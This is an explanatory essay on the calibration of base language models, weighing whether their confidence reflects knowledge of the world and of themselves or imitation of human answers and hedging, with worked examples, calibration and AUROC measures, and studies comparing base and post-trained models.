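# Does the Calibration of Base Language Models Reflect Knowledge or Imitation of Human Uncertainty?

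## What is calibration, and what would make it a sign of knowledge or of imitation?

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability should be correct. Base models, which have had only their initial training, are often close to calibrated on factual questions, although nobody trained them to judge whether an answer is right.

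A model's confidence may match its accuracy because the model has some grasp of what it knows and what it doesn't. The match may instead arise because the model has absorbed how often people write each answer, and people, taken together, may be right about as often as they agree. The difference matters in practice because confidence copied from people will mislead wherever the model's abilities differ from theirs.

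### From text to probabilities

Developers train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of web pages, books and code. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each position in the text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", the model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens.

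Training then compares this forecast with the token that actually came next. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next token was "women", the loss is −ln(0.06), or about 2.8. If the model had given "women" 50%, the loss would have been about 0.7. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens, with no step that checks whether the text is true. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the trained model's probabilities as closely approximating those of the tokens in its training text.

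Such a model can already answer questions. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If the program picks "David", it adds "David" to the text, runs the model again, and may then pick "Fincher".

The chat systems that the public uses are base models that developers have trained further, on examples of instructions with good responses and usually also by reward, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. These later stages are called post-training, and they produce a post-trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing part of recent gains in ability to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use. One base model can have several post-trained versions. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares three lines of post-training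 that start from the base model OLMo 3 7B: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reward directly, with no worked examples beforehand.

Post-training changes what a model's probabilities represent. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain why with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that estimates frequencies should give heads a probability of 60%, but a model rewarded for naming the right outcome does best by giving heads 100%. It is then right 60% of the time, against 52% if it names heads and tails in proportion (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so its 100% reflects the reward rather than how often the coin lands heads. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which makes the shift partial. Still, a finding about a post-trained model may not hold for its base model, and much of the research on confidence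 expressed in words concerns post-trained models.

### Calibration, with numbers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, give the standard formal condition. In slightly simpler notation:

Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Take all the answers that received confidence p, whatever p is, and the share of right ones must equal p. A finite test cannot check this at every value, so researchers sort answers into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a calibration curve, and a perfectly calibrated model's curve runs along the diagonal. Here is an invented case of 100 answers:

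| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 6 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 points |
| 30% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20 points |

Calibration error is the average gap. The usual formula, as in *Rescaling confidence* (2026), weights each group by its share of the answers, which here gives

(50/100 × 0.06) + (30/100 × 0) + (20/100 × 0.20) = 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The model is overconfident at the top of its range and underconfident at the bottom. Its average confidence (69%) and its overall accuracy (70%) almost coincide, so a comparison of the two averages would have missed both faults.

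The calibration error depends on how the answers are grouped. If all 100 answers go into a single group, the error falls to 1 point. Lin and colleagues use groups of equal size, so that every gap counts the same, while other researchers use groups that cover equal ranges of confidence. Calibration errors from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable. The error also depends on the questions, since a model can be well calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on arithmetic.

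### What calibration leaves out

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a confidence score that gives every answer 60%, on questions where 60% of the answers are right. Its calibration error is zero, but it is useless for deciding which answers to believe because right and wrong answers get the same score.

Such a score lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count half. If every answer gets 60% confidence, every pair is a tie and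 AUROC is 0.5, the chance level. Perfect separation gives 1. In the invented case above, 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,104 of them and ties in 652, so AUROC is (1,104 + 326) / 2,100, or about 0.68.

The opposite failure also occurs. Steyvers and Peters show that GPT-3.5, a post-trained model from OpenAI, was overconfident throughout on multiple-choice questions, even though its confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well (AUROC 0.778). Some researchers report the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The constant 60% scores 0.24, and a model that gives 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one scores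 0.

When a model's confidence discriminates only weakly between right and wrong answers, withholding the least confident answers also removes many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on a quarter of its answers and had an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% in this way removed 52% of its correct answers.

The constant score matters to the question of knowledge versus imitation because it shows how little a model may need to learn to have a good calibration curve. A model could have one if it learned only its average success rate on trivia and gave that as its confidence in every answer. The same is true of a model that learned separate averages for history, sport and chemistry but could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones within each subject.

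### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers get a language model's numerical confidence in three ways, and the same model can be well calibrated under one method and poorly calibrated under another.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read the token probability directly. This works best when a single token carries the whole answer, as when the model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter. Free-form answers are harder because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all make the same claim and split its probability among them. Each wording may therefore have a low probability even when the model is nearly certain of the claim. Lin and colleagues describe this as the difference between uncertainty over tokens and uncertainty over claims. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoid the problem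 by showing the model a proposed answer and asking whether it is true or false. The probability of "True", which they call P(True), then measures the model's confidence in the claim, regardless of wording.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. Sampled confidence is the share of the answers that agree in meaning with the most common one. In an example from Keeling and Street, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials has a confidence of about 95% in that answer. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence is 40%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a second language model to reduce each full-sentence reply to a short answer before counting.

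The count depends on the temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before it samples an answer. A temperature of 1 leaves them as they were after training. If each director's name is one token, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises Fincher's 40% to about 79%, although the model has not changed. Keeling and Street argue that only 1 has a claim to be the natural setting, because it is typically the one used during training.

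The most obvious way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model. Stated confidence is whatever the model writes about its own certainty, such as "75%" or "probably". It is convenient, and it is the only form that most users see. But the model generates "75%" in the same way as it generates "Fincher", by giving probabilities to tokens, and nothing in that process guarantees a connection between the number it writes and the probability behind its answer.

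Kadavath and colleagues add a measure that needs extra training. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. To obtain it, they add a small output to the model and train both together on a record of the model's right and wrong answers. A probe is a related but lighter tool that leaves the model unchanged. It is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its internal layers.

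### Four readings of a good calibration curve

Suppose a model gives 70% probability to "Canberra" and 30% to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and across many questions, the answers it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. What does the 70% measure?

The model's probability may express knowledge of the world, reflecting the weight of everything the model has learned that bears on the question. For Australia's capital, that includes atlases and encyclopedia entries that favour Canberra, and looser associations that favour Sydney. Such a model could favour the true answer even where most writers get it wrong, because it draws on more than how many writers give each answer. "Knowledge" here means only information that bears on which answer is right. Keeling and Street examine at length the separate question of whether a language model has degrees of belief as people do, and find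 the idea plausible but the evidence inconclusive.

Calibration may express self-knowledge, which is information about the model's own ability beyond how hard the question is in general. A model can judge that a question about an obscure rodeo is hard without self-knowledge, but it needs self-knowledge to recognize that it has the answer when another model of similar strength does not. Kadavath and colleagues raise the concern that their own P(IK) might have learned to respond to general difficulty instead. Self-knowledge also doesn't require introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can answer questions about its own knowledge through a separate self-modelling circuit, without introspecting on its activations.

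A third possibility is that the model imitates people's answers. It gives "Canberra" 70% because 70% of the people who write on the subject write "Canberra". Such a model can still be calibrated. Take all the questions on which 70% of writers agree on the leading answer. The model gives each of those answers 70%, so it is calibrated on these questions if the leading answer is right on 70% of them. Its calibration therefore depends entirely on the writers, and it copies their faults too. Wagner and Abend give the example of the Earth's shape. If 80% of people say that it is round, 10% that it is flat and 10% that they are not sure, a model that copies these shares gives "round" 80%, which is far too low for a settled fact.

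Kadavath and colleagues, who studied mainly base models, acknowledged this gap in their evidence. They described pretraining, the initial training on text, as a form of human imitation, and said their analysis "does not differentiate between 'the truth' and 'what humans say'". By their account, even the P(True) question asks about what humans accept as true. For future work, they were most interested in cases where an AI system knows something that conflicts with human knowledge or goes beyond it. In those cases, a match with human opinion would not be reassuring.

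The remaining reading, imitation of expressed confidence, applies only to stated confidence. People hedge in regular ways, such as writing "I think" about half-remembered dates and putting percentages on election forecasts, and a model can learn where such phrases go without using any information about its own answer. Lin and colleagues recognized that good calibration would not rule this out, writing that "a model could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual" without sharing that individual's beliefs. This imitation produces good calibration as long as the model copies the person's answers as well as their hedges. When the model gives its own answers, the confidence it copies still reflects the person's chance of being right.

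Some of these readings are compatible. Knowledge of the world and imitation of human answers lead to the same predictions on most questions, because people mostly write what is true. They differ only where writers are commonly wrong or leave the obvious unsaid. Imitation may well require knowledge, since knowing chemistry helps a model predict the next line of a competent chemistry textbook. A model could have self-knowledge in either case. Its token probabilities might also reflect real knowledge while the confidence figures it states are copied from human writing, because these are different outputs. The readings conflict when they are applied to the same number. If a model is much better or worse than human writers at a task, a stated 70% cannot fully follow both its own success rate and their confidence.

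The two readings predict different results in four kinds of test. The table lists the results to expect if calibration reflects only knowledge or only imitation, though in a real model it may well reflect both.

| Reading | Stated confidence | Activations | Distribution shift (unfamiliar material) | Comparisons between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | Can follow accuracy, if the model has learned to put its estimate into words | A probe finds truth even where popular opinion is wrong | Calibration lasts as far as the relevant knowledge does | A stronger model may judge a weaker one's answers better than the weaker one can |
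| Self-knowledge | Follows this model's accuracy, including where people's differs | Contain signs of the model's own success beyond general difficulty | Confidence follows the model's own strengths on new tasks | Each model predicts its own success better than an equally able model can |
| Imitation of answers | No direct prediction | Reflect how often people give each answer, with no separate sign of truth | Calibration fails where writers are few or often wrong | Models that learned from the same text share confident errors |
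| Imitation of expressed confidence | Follows the topics and phrasings that make people hedge | May hold better uncertainty than the model states | Fails where the model's abilities differ from people's | Models of unequal ability state similar confidence |

Stated confidence is most informative on tasks where people and models have different strengths. Lin and colleagues chose arithmetic for this reason. They took GPT-3, a base model, and trained it further to write confidence figures. GPT-3 outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than people on products such as 2 × 3 × 7. A model that imitated human confidence would therefore state high confidence in its wrong answers to such problems.

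If a probe of a model's activations picks out true statements better than chance, the activations contain information related to truth. But on ordinary facts, the probe would get the same result if the activations recorded only what most people say. It can therefore distinguish knowledge from imitation only on statements where truth and common opinion differ. Keeling and Street add that a probe could even succeed by detecting a state that represented something like desire, if its strength happened to correlate with truth.

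Loss of calibration under distribution shift is also ambiguous, because the model may have been copying people, or it may have had real knowledge that did not extend to the new material. If the model stays calibrated, the result is easier to interpret, provided that the material really is new and that giving every answer the same average confidence would not have done equally well.

Comparisons between models bear most directly on self-knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) gives the simplest version of the test: if a model had private information about its own correctness, it should predict which of its answers are right better than another model can. The two models need to be about equally capable, because a stronger model may predict better simply by knowing more of the answers, hiding any self-knowledge the weaker one has.

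## How well calibrated are base models, and when does it fail?

Early measurements showed poor calibration. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2, then the largest publicly available language models, on questions about science, common sense and short texts. A model's confidence in each candidate answer was the product of the answer's token probabilities, rescaled so that the confidences for all candidates summed to 1. This confidence was often close to 0 or 1 even when the answer was wrong. Asked which process yields oxygen and sugar, T5 put nearly all its probability on "respiration" and almost none on "photosynthesis".

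The poor calibration was partly due to wording. In one example, the right answer had a probability of 4% when phrased as "devoted" and 94% when phrased as "dedicated". Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases improved calibration.

The 2020 result is weaker evidence about base models than it seems. T5 and BART were trained mainly to restore missing pieces of text, not to continue it. UnifiedQA, which Jiang and colleagues single out as extraordinarily badly calibrated, is a version of T5 that other researchers trained further to answer questions.

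In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported nearly the opposite. They tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question, such as "Who was the first president of the United States?", and a lettered list of possible answers, and the model answered with one letter. The largest model's calibration curve ran close to the diagonal on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests. That model was also well calibrated on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for the models.

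Larger models were better calibrated in almost every case, and calibration also improved when the prompt included five example questions with answers. Larger models were more accurate too, but across the BIG-bench tasks the researchers saw no link between accuracy on a task and calibration on it. A model could do badly on a task and still be well calibrated if it gave its answers suitably low probabilities.

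Calibration was better with lettered options than in BIG-bench's own format, which lists the options without letters and makes the model write out its whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues also thought it crucial that the model see the options before choosing, so that paraphrases of an answer don't split its probability.

They then turned the same questions into true/false items, pairing each question once with the right answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. The 52-billion-parameter model was also well calibrated on these items, except when its probabilities were near 0% or 100%, where it was overconfident.

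### Failures in the same models

A model can answer a multiple-choice question by comparing the options with one another. To test whether it can also judge each option separately, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each MMLU question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model picked the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't fix the problem.

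The models also had trouble judging their own answers. Without worked examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. One likely reason is that a model's own wrong answers are plausible to it, while a randomly chosen wrong option is often easy to rule out. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models.

Even when P(True) was near 50%, the largest model gave noticeably higher values to its right answers than to its wrong ones, so it had discrimination without calibration. Worked examples from the task improved calibration much more than AUROC. They seem to have taught the model how to use the probability scale, but little about which answers were right.

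Showing the model several of its own attempts helped in a different way. The researchers sampled five answers to a question, listed them in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asked whether one of them was correct. For the third president of the United States, the list might be James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and the model would be asked whether "James Monroe" is right. The model can then compare that answer with the alternatives instead of judging it alone, which makes the task more like a multiple-choice question again. The list also shows how often each answer was sampled, here two out of five for Jefferson, which gives a crude estimate of the model's confidence.

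This improved P(True) considerably on trivia, arithmetic and filling in a missing word. The gain was smaller on programming tasks and mathematical word problems, perhaps because long solutions are rarely similar enough for a model to count repeats. Some of the good calibration curves on these harder tasks are less impressive than they look, because the smaller models got almost everything wrong and a low P(True) for every answer was enough to make them calibrated.

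### Before and after post-training

The best-known comparison of one model's calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots confidence against accuracy for the lettered options in a subset of MMLU. The base model's confidence almost exactly matches its accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.7 percentage points. After post-training, the error is 7.4 points. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI gave them, so the model had not become less able. OpenAI withheld the details of the training method, so the plots can't show which part of post-training worsened calibration.

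Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing on a smaller scale. They took their own models that had been post-trained with rewards to be helpful and harmless, and largely fixed their calibration on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5 for all of them. A higher temperature keeps the options in the same order but brings their probabilities closer together. If a model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, this setting lowers the first to about 68%.

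A single temperature adjustment restored calibration on all three tests, which it could not have done if post-training had scrambled the base model's preferences. This suggests that post-training had only exaggerated them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence to adjust a post-trained model's, without needing an answer key. On medical exam questions, this cut the calibration error of one post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 25.2 to 5.4 points. The base model doesn't have to be the one the post-trained model was built from. Using Google's Gemma 3 12B base model cut the error of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2 to 7.0 points.

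### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the GPT-4 comparison on MMLU with six models that anyone can download in both a base and a post-trained version. They tested the post-trained versions twice, once with a plain prompt like the base model's and once in their usual chat format. The calibration errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

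| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training causes most of the loss of calibration, and the chat format adds a little. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 42 points, about what it would have if it were certain of every answer. The base models are all fairly well calibrated, though their errors are well above the 0.7 points reported for GPT-4. Size makes little difference among the base models, and in the Gemma family the larger one is worse calibrated.

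Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured P(True) by proposing each of the four options in turn. Two of the base models had similar calibration errors, 2.1 points for Gemma 3 4B and 2.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, but Llama's P(True) was much better at distinguishing right options from wrong ones. One option in four is right, so a model that answered 25% every time would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma's Brier score was 0.188, so its P(True) gave almost no information about which option was right. Llama's score was 0.099, and lower scores are better.

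Lettered questions don't guarantee good calibration either. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) extended the GPT-4 test to harder material and to base and post-trained models from several developers. Calibration error was much higher on grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science questions than on MMLU, which mostly tests recall. They also found that errors were higher after post-training because many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. Mistral's models were an exception.

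Getting a base model to answer at all can be difficult. In preliminary tests by Müller and colleagues, base models often had none of the four answer letters among their 20 most probable next tokens. They wrote four prompts to find one that worked, and still had to leave out the base version of Gemma 3 27B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used another prompt, and the same model answered 73% of MMLU questions correctly.

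Studies disagree about whether post-training harms calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 and found lower calibration error and higher AUROC after post-training, across model sizes and three ways of measuring confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models and found the reverse, also by several measures. Prompts may explain part of the disagreement, since a base model that doesn't recognize the task will give poor probabilities even if it knows the answer. Most of the evidence still suggests that post-training harms calibration, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the test.

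The least favourable recent results for base models come from simple statements of fact. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) used 7,731 facts, such as where a person died. The researchers computed the probability of complete sentences, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and the same sentence with "Iran", and rescaled these so that the candidates summed to 1. The model never saw a list of options. Most of the 21 models that predict the next token were overconfident.

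Of those 21 models, 10 are base models and 11 are post-trained. Published errors for the base models range from 7.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma to 29.9 for Meta's smallest OPT model. The main results don't pair base and post-trained versions of the same model, so they can't show how much post-training contributed. Eight other models, trained to fill gaps in text, did much worse than any of the base models. That fits the poor results for T5 and BART in 2020.

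Larger models were better calibrated, mostly because they were more often right. From the smallest OPT model to the largest, accuracy rose from 16% to 43% and calibration error fell from 29.9 to 15.4 points. Average confidence must therefore have risen less than accuracy, from roughly 45% to 58%, which left the largest model still overconfident, but less so than the smallest. The effect of size may be specific to this kind of test, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated when confidence was measured by sampling.

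Rephrasing the statements helped most. Kissling and colleagues wrote each statement in five ways and averaged the model's confidence in its chosen answer, counting zero for any phrasing that led to a different answer. The largest OPT model's error fell from 15.4 to 2.4 points. Part of this gain is mechanical, because the zeros lower the confidence of models that were overconfident. But an answer that changes with the phrasing is also a real sign of doubt, which a single phrasing can't reveal.

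Adding hedges to the statements had a weaker effect. Adding "possibly" moved the calibration curves of Gemma 3 4B and 12B closer to the diagonal, in both the base and post-trained versions. Openings such as "I'm 25% confident that" had smaller and less consistent effects on calibration, and this particular opening lowered the 7-billion-parameter Gemma's accuracy by 15 points. Kissling and colleagues suggest that such phrases are too rare in training text for models to interpret them reliably.

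The number of candidates also matters. On a second test, in which models chose among four continuations of a Wikipedia passage, the base models' errors ran from 32 to 74 points. Kissling and colleagues attribute this to the small number of options, and they show that their own facts give similar errors with only five candidates. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base models in the table above had errors of 4 to 10 points on MMLU, which also has four options. Scoring whole sentences probably matters too, because a continuation's probability depends on its length and phrasing as well as its truth, and these differences multiply from token to token. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma chose the true continuation only 16.5% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so something other than truth was influencing its choices.

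### What does dependence on format count against?

Bad calibration in one format doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant information. When a base model is well calibrated on lettered options and badly calibrated on whole sentences, its parameters are the same and only the method of getting a probability from them differs. If probability is spread across paraphrases of an answer, or the model doesn't respond to the prompt with a letter, the problem is mainly in the measurement. The P(True) values near 50% were also mainly a measurement problem, since they already separated right answers from wrong ones.

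Dependence on format does count against the stronger claim that a model holds a single estimate of how likely a statement is to be true and uses it to answer every question about that statement. Such a model would choose "none of the above" whenever it gave the other options low odds, and its confidence in rival answers would add up to about 100%. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked post-trained models about each of four options separately, the total averaged between 135% and 315%, depending on the method. The total was higher when the prompt presented the option as the model's own answer than when a user proposed it. Nobody has shown that base models are this inconsistent, but their failure with "none of the above" suggests that they too are better at comparing answers than at judging one alone.

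The multiple-choice format also limits what the best results can prove. Lettered questions followed by their answers are common in exam papers and study guides, which are part of the text that base models learn to predict. We would expect good calibration in that format equally from a model that knows the subjects and from one that has learned how answer keys usually turn out.

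## Why does predicting text produce calibration at all?

Training lowers a base model's average log loss on the actual next tokens. It doesn't reward calibration directly, but any mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy raises the loss. The model can remove this part of the loss without learning any new facts.

### What a wrong confidence costs

Suppose that a model gives its leading answer 70% on a large group of questions, and that this answer is right on 60% of them. For simplicity, count only whether the leading answer is right or wrong. The penalty is −ln(0.7), or about 0.357, when it is right, and −ln(0.3), or about 1.204, when it is wrong. The expected loss is

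0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204 ≈ 0.696.

If the model lowers its confidence to 60%, the expected loss becomes

0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 ≈ 0.673.

The model still has the same leading answers and gets the same number right, but its loss has fallen by 0.023. At 70%, its loss was slightly higher than the 0.693 it would have had by giving every leading answer 50%.

A confidence of 60% gives the lowest expected loss here. If the model's confidence is p and its accuracy is q, the expected loss is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when the model is underconfident and positive when it is overconfident, so the loss is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. A reward for naming the right answer, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example, is not proper.

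*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes the same point about whole distributions. Minimizing log loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. A model that reduced this divergence to zero would be calibrated on that text. Real models don't get the divergence close to zero, so their good calibration needs further explanation.

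*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a language model's loss into three parts. The first is unavoidable, because nobody could predict every next word of a text. The second comes from information in the preceding text that the model fails to use. The third is calibration error, which a simple adjustment of the model's probabilities could remove without looking at the text again. A model can fail to use a great deal of information and still have no calibration error. For example, a model that ignored the preceding text and always gave each token its overall frequency would predict very badly but be perfectly calibrated.

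Ravanbakhsh and colleagues looked for remaining calibration error in 45 base models with 7 million to 72 billion parameters. They adjusted each model's probability for its most likely token using a formula with two adjustable numbers, which they fitted on half of a set of recent web texts and tested on the other half. This reduced loss by at most 0.044%, and slightly increased it for one model. More flexible adjustments to the whole distribution reduced loss by less than 0.34%. Their estimates imply that roughly half the loss of a model with 410 million parameters was avoidable in principle, so nearly all of that avoidable loss seems to come from missing information. A better adjustment might still find calibration error that these missed.

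*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short version of the argument for whole texts. It considers all texts to which the model assigns a probability above some threshold, and compares their total probability under the model with their share of the training text. If the two differ, multiplying those probabilities by a common factor slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss, so training would have stopped short of even a local minimum. A match between the two is a weak form of calibration, since it involves only one threshold.

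Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration to the training text is enough to explain why base models invent facts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can only spread its probability over the calendar, and a date drawn from that spread will usually be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be badly calibrated because people do state birthdays in the text it is trained to predict.

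### From tokens to meanings

Calibration on single tokens doesn't guarantee calibration on answers, because one answer can have many wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the loss argument to answers grouped by meaning. They define a model's confidence as the total probability of all the wordings of its most likely answer, and estimate it by sampling.

They consider corrections that multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The factor depends only on the model's confidence in that answer. Lowering that confidence from 70% to 60% requires a factor of about 0.643. This reduces the total for the leading answer's wordings from 70% to 45%, while the other answers keep their 30%. Dividing both by the new total of 75% gives 60% and 40%. The leading answer's wordings keep their proportions to one another.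 If the leading answer is right 60% of the time, the loss on complete answers falls by 0.023, exactly as in the simple case.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its leading answers if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its expected loss. The result holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping answers. When the correction is measured on a logarithmic scale, the slope of the loss equals confidence minus accuracy, so a model is calibrated exactly when the slope is zero at every level of confidence. Because the loss curve bends upward, a slope of zero means that the loss is at a minimum and no correction can lower it.

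They also prove a version for models that are only roughly calibrated. For log loss, it implies that the best correction reduces the loss by at least twice the square of the calibration error. If the error is 10 percentage points, the correction reduces the loss by at least 0.02 per answer, but if the error is 1 point, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.0002. Training should therefore push strongly against large errors and hardly at all against small ones. The proof generalizes a result for yes/no predictions in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), which bounds calibration error from above and below in terms of how much simple post-processing could reduce the loss.

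### The steps that remain conjectural

The theorem doesn't show that trained models are calibrated, because that depends on whether training leaves any of these corrections unused.

Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training leaves no loss-reducing corrections that the model could easily learn. They consider this modest because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor. An earlier theorem partly supports the assumption. If a small neural network can represent a set of corrections, then the lowest-loss network among slightly larger ones has little to gain from them. Measurements by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues support the assumption for single tokens, but they did not test corrections to meanings.

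Whether the assumption holds also depends on how people train models. Image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident, and Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to developers who care about accuracy and keep training after the loss on new images starts to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

It remains to say which corrections are easy. The correction applies to complete answers, but the model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting its probabilities at the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the adjustment. The model must multiply each possible next token's probability by

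1 + (f − 1) × g,

where f is the factor for the complete answer and g is the probability that the answer will end up with the leading meaning if the model writes that token. It then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that "Paris" is the leading answer, with a confidence of 70% that should be 60%, so that f is 0.643. Three possible first tokens would change as follows.

| First token | Probability of ending up at "Paris" (g) | Multiplier | Multiplier after rescaling |
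|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 100% | 0.643 | 0.857 |
| "The" | 70% | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| "Rome" | 0% | 1.000 | 1.333 |

"The" keeps its probability because it doesn't commit the model to any answer. The model makes the rest of the correction when it reaches the name of the city.

To do this, the model needs two pieces of information before it starts writing its answer. The first is its overall confidence in the leading answer, which determines f, and the second is where each possible first token is likely to lead. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if this information is available, a small addition to the model is enough to make the correction, but they do not prove that training would find that addition.

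Their main conjecture is therefore that a base model should be calibrated on the meanings of its answers if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. Most models should be able to do this when asked for the capital of France. But if a problem takes ten steps of arithmetic, a model may be unable to predict its answer until it has worked through them.

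### Is predicting one's own answers self-knowledge?

The condition requires a model to predict what it will write, but not whether this will be right. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" 95 times out of 100 when asked for Australia's capital can meet the condition by predicting that it will give that answer 95% of the time. When the whole answer is a single token, every model meets the condition trivially, because its probabilities for that token are the distribution of its answers. Only longer answers require the model to predict beyond the next token.

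Accuracy enters through the training text, so the model doesn't need to know which answer is correct or have a way to check. Across many questions on which the model gives its leading answer a probability of 70%, training moves that probability toward the rate at which the answer actually follows in the text. The model needs only to respond to its own degree of confidence, and the text determines how much confidence is appropriate on average.

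The information also doesn't have to be private to the model. A second model trained on the same text might predict the first model's answers just as well, and that wouldn't make the first model any less calibrated. So the condition is weaker than self-knowledge. A model might also have self-knowledge, but the theory can explain good calibration without it.

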